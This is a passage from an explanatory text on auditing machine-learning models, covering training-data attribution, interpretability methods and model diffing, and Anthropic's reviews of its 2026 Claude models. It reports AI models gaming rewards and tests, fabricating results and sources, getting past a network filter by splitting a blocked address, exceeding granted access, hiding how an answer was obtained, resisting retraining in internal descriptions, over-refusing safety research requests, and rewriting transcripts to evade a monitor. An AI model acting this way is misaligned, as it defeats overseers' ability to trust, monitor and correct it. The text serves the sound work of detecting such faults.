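A positive score means that z helped the model with z′, and a negative score means that it did harm. (The influence function has the opposite sign, because it measures a rise in the loss.)

Suppose a model has only two inputs, each 1 or 0, for whether an X-ray has a shadow on the lung and whether it has a hospital tag. With the loss used for the pneumonia detector, the gradient for an image is (p − y) × (shadow, tag), where p is the predicted probability that the patient is sick, and y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. The model wrongly classifies a healthy patient, whose X-ray has a tag and no shadow, as sick, and the auditor wants to know why. At the first checkpoint, the model gives every image a probability of 0.5. At the second, it gives 0.9 to images with a tag and no shadow, and 0.6 to images with a shadow and no tag. The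 gradients for the misclassified patient are therefore (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.9). The step size is 0.1.

| Training image | Gradient, checkpoint 1 | Gradient, checkpoint 2 | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tag, no shadow | (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.1) | −0.025 − 0.009 = −0.034 |
| Healthy, tag, no shadow | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.9) | 0.025 + 0.081 = 0.106 |
| Sick, shadow, no tag | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0 |

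The tagged images of sick patients pushed the model towards its mistake, and the untagged image had no effect. The auditor can use the scores to find the right images, but a person still has to notice that the images share a tag.

To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues put wrong labels on 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then used TracIn to rank every training image by its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high, because the model learns little about its wrong label from other images. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The top 20% of the rankings from influence functions and one other method contained fewer than half, though the influence functions, like TracIn, used only the network's last layer to save computation.

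The experiment also gives a reason to keep several checkpoints. An early checkpoint was more useful for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one for finding mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. In a similar test on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training was more informative than the last one, because gradients become small once the loss levels off.

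Near-copies in the data are another reason to prefer TracIn. If a training set contains the same page twice, removing one copy changes the model little, so influence functions can give both copies low scores even when together they had a large effect.

A simple search can be enough to trace text that a model has memorised. OLMoTrace, a tool that Barez and colleagues describe, searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word. It can't show how a model combined several sources into a new answer. Gradient methods can find such influences, but their errors accumulate over a long training run and their results vary from one run to the next. Removing the examples they identify can also have side effects. In one study, deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. The developer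 therefore has to test the retrained model for new faults as well as the original fault.

### Tracing a behaviour to a stage of training

Different organisations may carry out different stages of training. If a hospital adapts a model that another company pretrained, and the result is biased, the hospital will want to know which stage introduced the bias. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage S on the model's answer to an input x as:

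τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here γ is a measure of performance, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen answer, and θ stands for the final parameters. "Without S" means that training skipped the updates in that stage and carried out the rest. The method estimates τ without retraining:

1. For each update in the stage, record how it changed the parameters and the momentum, a running total of past gradients that also affects the next update.
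2. Calculate how the later updates would have enlarged or reduced this change by the end of training.
3. Add up the resulting changes to the final parameters, and multiply the total by the gradient of γ.

Only the last multiplication depends on x, so an auditor can reuse the rest of the calculation for any new input. The calculation includes the training settings as well as the data. In one test, Zhang and colleagues cut the step size to a tenth partway through training, and the later updates had a smaller effect.

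Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two datasets with known confounders. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the task was to recognise blonde hair, which is correlated with gender. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the task was to recognise toxic ones, which mention race, gender or religion more often. The researchers divided an ordinary training run into ten stages, estimated how much each stage had made the model's output match the confounder, and then retrained the model without the stages that had the strongest effects.

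On CelebA, skipping the two stages that had most strengthened the link with gender lowered the log-likelihood of the confounder by 0.113, and skipping the stage that had most weakened the link raised it by 0.086. These effects are modest, since a fall of 0.113 multiplies a probability by about 0.89. On CivilComments, eight stages had strengthened the link and two had weakened it. Skipping the three that had most strengthened it lowered the likelihood of the confounder, and skipping the two that had weakened it raised that likelihood. A skipped stage may also have taught the model something useful about hair or toxicity, so Zhang and colleagues present the scores as a guide to what to inspect rather than as a repair.

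In another experiment, they trained models in three stages, each on different data, and compared the estimated effect of each stage with the result of retraining without it. The chest X-rays came from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the real effects.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
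| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In theory, early stages are the hardest to judge, because the upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of updates that follow. The CelebA results fit this, but the X-ray results do not.

The method works best when a fault enters training at a particular time. Zhang and colleagues added images with a hidden trigger to a training set, and found them less reliably when they were spread evenly over the run than when they were concentrated in a few batches. A hospital tag would also be hard to trace, because random shuffling puts tagged images into nearly every batch. The method also requires a detailed log of the run, and nobody has yet shown that it is practical for the largest models.

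### What one developer found in its own records

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published several accounts of how it reviews training. One of them, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of partners in April 2026. Before training, Anthropic checked the reinforcement learning environments for possible reward hacks and for instructions that did not match the scoring. It found and fixed many problems. It has not measured what share of problems this check catches, and it knows that some faulty environments got through.

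The next check, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model, was an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts throughout training. In about 0.05% of all episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet. In about 0.01% of all episodes, it succeeded and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. In about 0.2%, it responded to a block by gaining more access to its computer than the task allowed. The review also found that the model had deleted failing tests, invented missing input data and cited sources it had not consulted.

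Rates this low are the reason to automate the review. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successful case of the network hack.

Anthropic ran the monitoring on transcripts with known faults to measure how much it misses. It detected all the datasets that earlier research had shown to cause wider misbehaviour. It also flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that staff would have treated them as severe problems in a real run. The misses included hacks in which the model did only the graded part of a task, and one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The monitor classed one attempted hack as inefficient tool use, and passed another because the instructions had described the behaviour as permissible.

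Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably flagged, to make the hacks harder to notice. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. The 90% figure applies to hacks that people already knew about, so it is not an estimate for new kinds.

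The monitor, like a test set, should stay out of training, because a model trained to satisfy the monitor might learn to hide its hacks. When monitoring reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a small, separate test that reproduces it, develops a fix against that test, and uses training data that differ from both.

A programming error weakened another source of evidence, the model's written reasoning. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the error gave the code that calculated the reward access to this reasoning. Reviewers read the reasoning to understand what the model is doing, but rewarding it can teach a model to write what scores well. Anthropic does not know how much this changed Mythos Preview. The error had also affected two earlier models.

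Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviour when staff began using early versions of the model internally. According to the company, the training review had shown loosely similar reward hacking, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. The company then added training environments that penalised such behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a fault in training tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Some tasks began at a login page but gave the model no password, so training rewarded it for guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Staff found the fault by reading transcripts early in the run and removed the affected environments from later runs. In a test built from environments without the fault, Mythos 5.1 and every other Claude model tested still guessed passwords every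 time, so it is hard to tell how much of the habit came from this run.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. One model tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic looked for the cause in training data going back to the Claude 4 models but found no definite one. The tendency appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an Anthropic post from August 2026, reports that the company had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and that some would stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand.

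Outsiders cannot check these figures without the transcripts, and Anthropic removed some passages from the risk update before publishing it. Other training records are private too. For example, Barez and colleagues note that OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training procedure that makes its gpt-oss models much harder to retrain for other purposes than comparable public models.

### Faults that the training data do not show

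Anthropic divides the possible sources of misbehaviour according to whether a reviewer could detect them in the post-training data.

| Source | Detectable in post-training data? | How the fault arises |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | Training rewards a fault, such as writing expected test results into code, and the model repeats it in use |
| Emergent | Yes | Training rewards a narrow fault, and the model develops different and possibly worse ones |
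| Pretraining | No | The model learns a fault from its original text, and post-training does not remove it |
| Proxy | No | Each example is harmless, but the mixture is unbalanced and teaches the wrong rule |
| Deceptive | No | The model conceals its aims and behaves well throughout training |

In one example of a proxy fault, from Anthropic, a Claude model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. An imbalance between training datasets had linked refusal to certain features of a prompt's style. The model learned this shortcut even though a reviewer could have approved every training example. Staff found the fault by showing that these features changed the refusal rate, and they corrected the balance of the data.

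Anthropic expects pretraining and proxy faults to be less severe than the others, because it sees no reason why they would add up to a consistent or secret aim. This expectation is based on an argument about likely causes, not a measurement. Anthropic also thinks the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview is mainly accidental misgeneralisation, which it would not expect to see directly in training.

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, because even a careful reader of the data would find nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes became obsessed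 with them too, naming the cat as its favourite animal and answering in cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller public model. Barez and colleagues cite later work that traced the transfer to a small number of tokens in the data.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The paper concentrates on public models because OpenAI does not publish the details of how its service retrains models. Without those details, it is difficult to tell whether LoRA also explains the OpenAI results.

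Filtering the numbers for mentions of cats would not have helped. The most useful record here is the name of the model that generated the data, because an auditor could then test that model for unwanted traits. This matters outside the laboratory too, because developers now routinely train models on the output of other models. Anthropic, for example, lists such synthetic data among the training material for Mythos Preview.

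## How can one find out which features a model uses?

An auditor has to examine the finished model itself to find out which features it depends on, because the data show only what it could have learned and the training records show only how its behaviour developed. With an image model, the easiest starting point is a single decision, such as the classification of one X-ray as "sick".

### Tracing one decision back to the pixels

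A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights and adds up the products. It usually replaces a negative sum with zero, then passes on the result, which is called its activation. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For an image, people usually display the scores as a heatmap.

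Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backwards from the output. It divides the model's score among the neurons in the last layer according to what each one contributed. It then divides each neuron's portion among the neurons below it, and continues down to the pixels. The rule for each step is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has already received. The fraction is neuron i's share of the total input to neuron j. These shares add up to 1, so every neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. The relevance in each layer, including the pixels, therefore adds up to the model's score. This is called the conservation property.

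Suppose a small network has two inputs, each 1 or 0, for a shadow on the lung and a hospital tag. An X-ray has both. The network has two neurons, A and B:

- A = 1 × shadow + 3 × tag = 4
- B = 2 × tag = 2
- Score = 0.5 × A + 2 × B = 2 + 4 = 6

A contributed 2 to the score and B contributed 4. A quarter of A's input came from the shadow, so the shadow gets a quarter of A's relevance.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total |
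|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance received from the score | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Passed on to the shadow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Passed on to the tag | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The heatmap would therefore be bright at the tag and faint at the lung. An auditor can check this by erasing the tag. A then falls to 1, B to 0, and the score from 6 to 0.5, which is consistent with the heatmap.

Conservation ensures that the scores add up, but they can still be misleading. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it detects a shadow or a tag, and an image has both. A method that treats the two alike and conserves the total must give each 0.5, but erasing the tag would not change the output, because the shadow is enough. The rule is also unstable when contributions cancel. If a neuron receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, the total is 1, and the rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 10 and by −9. Practical versions add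 a small constant to the denominator, which steadies the scores but makes conservation approximate. Theorems also limit what attribution can establish, so an auditor should test what a heatmap suggests by editing the image and running the model again.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can study 100,000 heatmaps, and someone who looks at only 20 could easily miss a shortcut that affects one image in 50. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each:

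1. Calculate a heatmap for every image of one class, such as horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, so that the comparison depends on where the relevance lies and not on fine detail.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Build a matrix, called the Laplacian, with each heatmap's total link strength on the diagonal and minus the strength of each link elsewhere. Calculate its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how well the links hold the whole collection together.
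5. Count the eigenvalues close to zero. This is roughly the number of separate groups.
6. Sort the heatmaps into that many groups and look at examples from each.

For example, four heatmaps might form two linked pairs, with no link between the pairs. The eigenvalues would then be 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. A weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs would raise one of the zeros to about 0.1, which is still far below 2, so the two groups would remain easy to see.

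Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs. In one group of horse pictures, the heatmaps showed relevance on a copyright tag at the edge of the photograph and not on the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. The researchers confirmed that the classifier used the tag by editing some pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car as a horse.

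A copyright tag is an easy case because it has a fixed shape and usually appears in the same part of the picture. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with few images and a very strong spurious correlation. They used it to identify the images that contained the confounder, since many methods for correcting a model need this information. It worked poorly when the features were complex and when some groups were very small. Complex features may be hard to tell apart because a heatmap may highlight an animal whether the model uses its colour or its shape. A handful of unusual images may be too few to form a group, although these are the ones that could expose the shortcut. Even so, Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

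### Testing for a concept

A heatmap shows where the relevance lies, and a person has to guess what the model detected there. An auditor who already suspects a particular feature can test for it more directly with a concept activation vector, a technique that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The auditor needs white-box access and two sets of examples:

1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and a comparison set without it.
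2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations in one layer. Each image becomes a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. It places a flat boundary between them.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.

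The model's sensitivity to the concept for an image x is then:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the layer's list of activations for the image, and h is the rest of the network, which turns these activations into a score for one class. The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the score changes with each activation. Multiplying it by v, the direction of the concept, gives the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class by the share of its images with a positive sensitivity.

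Suppose a layer has two neurons. The activation a₁ is 1 for X-rays with a tag and 0 for those without, and a₂ measures how dark a shadow is. The tag's direction is (1, 0). If the model's score for "sick" is 2a₁ + 3a₂, the gradient is (2, 3), and the sensitivity to the tag is 2. If the score is instead 3a₂, the gradient is (0, 3), and the sensitivity to the tag is 0.

Two sets of images usually differ in more than one way. If all the tagged X-rays come from one hospital, the direction may represent that hospital's scanner instead of the tag. An auditor can reduce this risk by adding a tag to copies of untagged X-rays and comparing them with the originals. A layer with thousands of neurons also lets a classifier separate almost any two small sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different comparison images and check that the result differs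 from what random sets produce.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to work on language between about 2015 and 2019, when researchers trained them to predict properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length from the layers of language models. This work produced a long list of information that the models contained.

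A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. In the two-neuron example, a probe could read the tag from a₁ with perfect accuracy in both models, but the model whose score is 3a₂ would produce the same outputs if a₁ were always zero.

A network's activations often contain information the network doesn't use, because its early layers stay close to the input, which contains everything the network could use. A probe might therefore identify which hospital an X-ray came from using the activations of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model, even if the model itself didn't use that information.

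A complex probe can also compute a property itself from other information in the activations. To test for this with a control task, the auditor gives the examples arbitrary labels, trains the same kind of probe on them and compares the accuracy. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what the model encodes. Conversely, a simple probe can miss information that the model encodes in a form the probe cannot decode.

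To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to change the activations and observe the output. In amnesic probing, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues cover, the auditor removes the information and lets the model finish its calculation. With a single direction v, the new activations are:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

Suppose an X-ray has a tag and a faint shadow, so that a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0.2. Removing the tag's direction changes a₁ to 0 and leaves a₂ at 0.2. The score from the model that uses the tag falls from 2.6 to 0.6, while the other model's score stays at 0.6.

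The results of this test are harder to interpret in real networks. The altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training, which alone may change the output, so the auditor should also remove random directions for comparison. The network may also hold the same information in several places, in which case removing it from one may change little.

### Splitting activations into features

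Heatmaps and concept vectors are less helpful for large language models because the input is text, the important features are often abstract, and an auditor may not know which concepts to test for. A language model also produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every token in every layer.

Examining one neuron at a time rarely works, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting these directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover the separate features. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from them:

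z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part of this loss is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second part penalises large feature values, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at once. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. The language model itself does not change.

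Suppose x is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild x exactly with a value of 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (0, 1), or with a value of 5 for (0.6, 0.8) alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the two features and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

The penalty also makes feature values slightly too small. Many newer autoencoders leave it out and keep the k largest values, setting the rest to zero.

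A feature found in this way has a direction but no name, so researchers, or a language model they use, read the texts that activate it most strongly and write a label. The label can be too broad, or can describe a word that often appears alongside whatever actually activates the feature. It therefore needs testing on new texts, including texts that differ only in the supposed feature.

Sparse autoencoders have several known faults. The most serious for an auditor is that the features they find depend on the random numbers that training starts from. The activations (3, 4) in the example above have two exact descriptions, and a real collection of activations has far more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that they shared only about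 30% of their features. A feature found in one run but not another may still be real, so a feature's absence from a single run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Barez and colleagues list other failures, including dead features that never activate and features that duplicate one another. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder divides one feature into narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one already carries its information. For example, a feature for "the patient is a woman" might not activate on the word "pregnant", because the feature for pregnancy already includes that information. An auditor who used the general feature to find every place where the model represents a patient's sex would miss these cases.

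The rebuilt activations are also incomplete, and a fault could lie in the missing part. In Wu and Che's work on comparing models, described below, the features left between 31% and 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, even for the models the features were trained on.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Most language models in use are adapted from earlier ones. An auditor who trusts the earlier model can look only for what changed, which is called model diffing. This is a smaller task than explaining the whole model.

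Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare two versions through their logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the change is:

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x)

B is the base model and FT is the fine-tuned version, which has had further training on a smaller set of data. The standard procedure has three steps:

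1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
3. Count how often each token appears in the lists, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

The web text does not have to be about the fine-tuning subject. A model fine-tuned on articles about cake will not mention cake in a football report, because the word is still very unlikely there. But the logit of "cake" can be higher than before fine-tuning at thousands of positions. If the vocabulary had 128,000 tokens and the changes were random, each token would appear in about 23 of the 30,000 lists, so a token that appears in thousands of them stands out.

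Counting produces a single list, even when fine-tuning has taught the model several things. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues also use non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the logit rises into a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They then approximate M as the product of two smaller tables, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. The auditor chooses the number of topics.

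One test of this method used a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and Python code comments. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. The fragments came from headings in the artificial documents used for fine-tuning, so the method also detected a side effect unrelated to either subject.

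An earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference between two models' activations and uses the result to find relevant tokens. It relies on a strong signal and performs worse when developers mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as they often do. Kocher and colleagues compared it with Diff Mining on mixtures with up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio. A GPT-5-based auditing program that could also question both models described the subject of the fine-tuning more accurately with Diff Mining's tokens than with those from the Activation Difference Lens.

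Another approach, logit diff amplification, increases the difference between the two models' logits while one model generates text, so that rare behaviours occur more often. If the relevant tokens are still very unlikely, the auditor may have to increase the difference so much that the text stops making sense. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only analyses the logits and generates no text.

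The hardest test used a public model based on Llama 3.3 70B. Its makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and then to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs without using questions about them. "Chocolate" was high on the list, matching the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Several variants of "AI" were at the top, reflecting the theme all 52 beliefs share.

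These tokens are only hints. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, was matched to a hidden belief that reward models penalise one particular kind of variable in Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without such a list would see "Kotlin" and would still have to ask the model many questions about it. The results also depend on the text used. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, linked to a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds. It therefore makes sense to include text that resembles the model's stated use.

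A rise in a token's logit is a change in the model's output, whereas a probe may find information that the model never uses. The method also needs no access to the network's internals. It needs the full logits of both versions, so someone who can only read a model's answers cannot use it, and both versions must divide text into the same tokens. A fault that both versions share would not appear, because the difference in logits would be zero.

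### Comparing a model with several others

An auditor without a trusted earlier version of a model can use other developers' models as a reference. But separately trained autoencoders produce separate lists of features, so feature 500 in one model does not correspond to feature 500 in another. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one set of sparse features, an atlas, on several models at once. The atlas converts the activations of all these models on the same text into one list of feature values, z. A separate decoder D for each model rebuilds that model's activations from z. Training minimises the total share of variance that the decoders leave unexplained.

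To add a new model, the auditor runs the same text through the reference models and the new one, keeps the features fixed, and fits only a new decoder. This reuses all the earlier work on naming the features. The remainder is:

r = h − Dz

Here h denotes the new model's activations. The auditor trains another sparse autoencoder on r to find features that the reference models do not account for.

Wu and Che used five public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each with 65,536 features, and then added the missing model to each. In all six tests with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, the feature for the objective ranked first among the new features.

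Wu and Che also examined Qwen without planting anything. Replacing its activations with the atlas's version disturbed its predictions about seven times as much as the same replacement did for the reference models. Some of the unexplained features were active in text that justified emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, or putting public order ahead of individual rights. When they strengthened or weakened these features, Qwen changed how often it refused political questions and wrote in terms of law and order, but its answers to 100 unrelated prompts did not change. This experiment is good evidence that Qwen uses the features, which a probe alone could not have shown.

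Wu and Che emphasise that the result is relative to the four reference models. A feature missing from those models is not necessarily a fault, and a fault that all four share would look normal. The remainder also includes much besides unusual behaviour. The atlas left unexplained 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, partly because a few dimensions with extremely large values are hard to reconstruct.

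### What Anthropic found inside its own models

Anthropic used several of these methods to examine its Claude models before releasing them in 2026. For Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. An automated process compared contrasting pairs of texts to find features for a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress. During post-training, the company regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which the activity of one of these features was in the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

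In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for files on how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of an error in the environment, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround, which a reviewer might have approved as sensible. The label describes texts that activate the feature, and is not evidence that the model felt guilty. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding an action that the model represents as wrong could teach it to disregard restrictions elsewhere.

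The features also helped to distinguish an accident from the cover-up that followed it. An early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No concerning features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that this was a mistake. Features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the answer without disclosing its source, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Anthropic has not observed such a cover-up in the final version.

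Anthropic tested whether internal features affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it runs. Anthropic took real transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each transcript just before this action and let the model continue many times, with and without steering. Adding directions associated with calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Directions associated with frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

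Another experiment shows that a feature's effect can be hard to predict from its label. An early version of the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Both weakening and strengthening this feature made such searches less common. When it was weakened, the model tried only ordinary methods, and when it was strengthened, the model identified the search as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, strengthening a feature moderately made the bad behaviour more common, while strengthening it a lot made the behaviour rarer. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and the fact that it is wrong. A monitor can still use them to find transcripts worth reading, but suppressing a feature because its label sounds dangerous could remove what causes the model to refuse.

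Anthropic had much less success in explaining how these behaviours developed. It used transcripts cut off just before a bad action to compare the model before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and exceeding the user's instructions had increased the most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The company could not trace these changes to particular features. A feature's effect often changed during training, and how strongly it influenced behaviour was not clearly related to how much its activity had shifted. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases was more useful, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

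### Turning activations into sentences

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude model then investigated the most concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates the activations at a single token into a short English description. The investigating model looked for places where these descriptions differed from what Mythos 5 had written.

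In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct access to the internet, and a filter had blocked a web address. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into pieces so that the filter would not recognise it. The descriptions of its activations referred to a trick for getting past the filter. In another test, the model received only a placeholder for an image but described the image in detail, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. Both sets of descriptions match the model's visible behaviour, which makes them more credible.

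The evidence is weaker when only the descriptions point to a motive. The model once stopped a search after a single step, though the search was meant to be exhaustive. The descriptions referred to running out of tokens, although a counter showed that 2.43 million remained. A mistaken association with a low budget would explain why it stopped, but other causes are possible. In a conversation about retraining, the model calmly declined to consent and said it would not resort to sabotage, while the descriptions mentioned resisting an "unjust shutdown". Anthropic warns against treating this as the model's real attitude, because the subject of the conversation could have prompted the description.

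Such tools can produce made-up details, so Anthropic treats a description as a sign that the model associates its situation with a concept, not as proof that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. When examining Mythos Preview, the company gave more weight to concepts that appeared at several tokens. Probe names need the same caution. A probe for "feeling bored" usefully flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution it had found in the project's history, but boredom does not explain the copying.

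Anthropic repeated this kind of investigation for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It mostly used transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model. It sorted the findings into ten patterns, such as leaving out an important caveat, treating a conversation as a graded exercise, or representing the user as having approved an action when the user had not. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its new strategy had won "decisively" in its runs. The model could not run code, and the descriptions of its activations referred to the result as invented. Anthropic considers none of the ten patterns a sign of serious misalignment. Because it chose transcripts that already looked concerning, the findings do not show how common any of the patterns are in ordinary use.

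The difference between having information and using it also matters when interpreting the growing evidence that models recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 received a high score for this awareness. A high score means an automated judge saw a link between the awareness and a specific choice, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed.

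### How far to trust this evidence

Barez and colleagues ask in their survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable, or sufficient, for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that conceals its aims. They also warn of false confidence. An explanation that is only partly right can lead an auditor to approve a model because the features the explanation covers look harmless. They see studying a model's internals as one method among several, to be used alongside behavioural tests.

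They also cite recent calls for higher scientific standards, which say that a claim about a model's internals should be reproducible and lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The claim that the classifier relied on the copyright tag meets this standard. It led to the prediction that the classifier would label a car as a "horse" if the tag were added to the image, and anyone with the classifier and an image editor could check this. Many of the findings about Claude do not meet the standard yet. Some rest on steering experiments, but others rest on a single transcript and a description that may be partly invented, and outside researchers cannot repeat any of this work without access to the models' internals.

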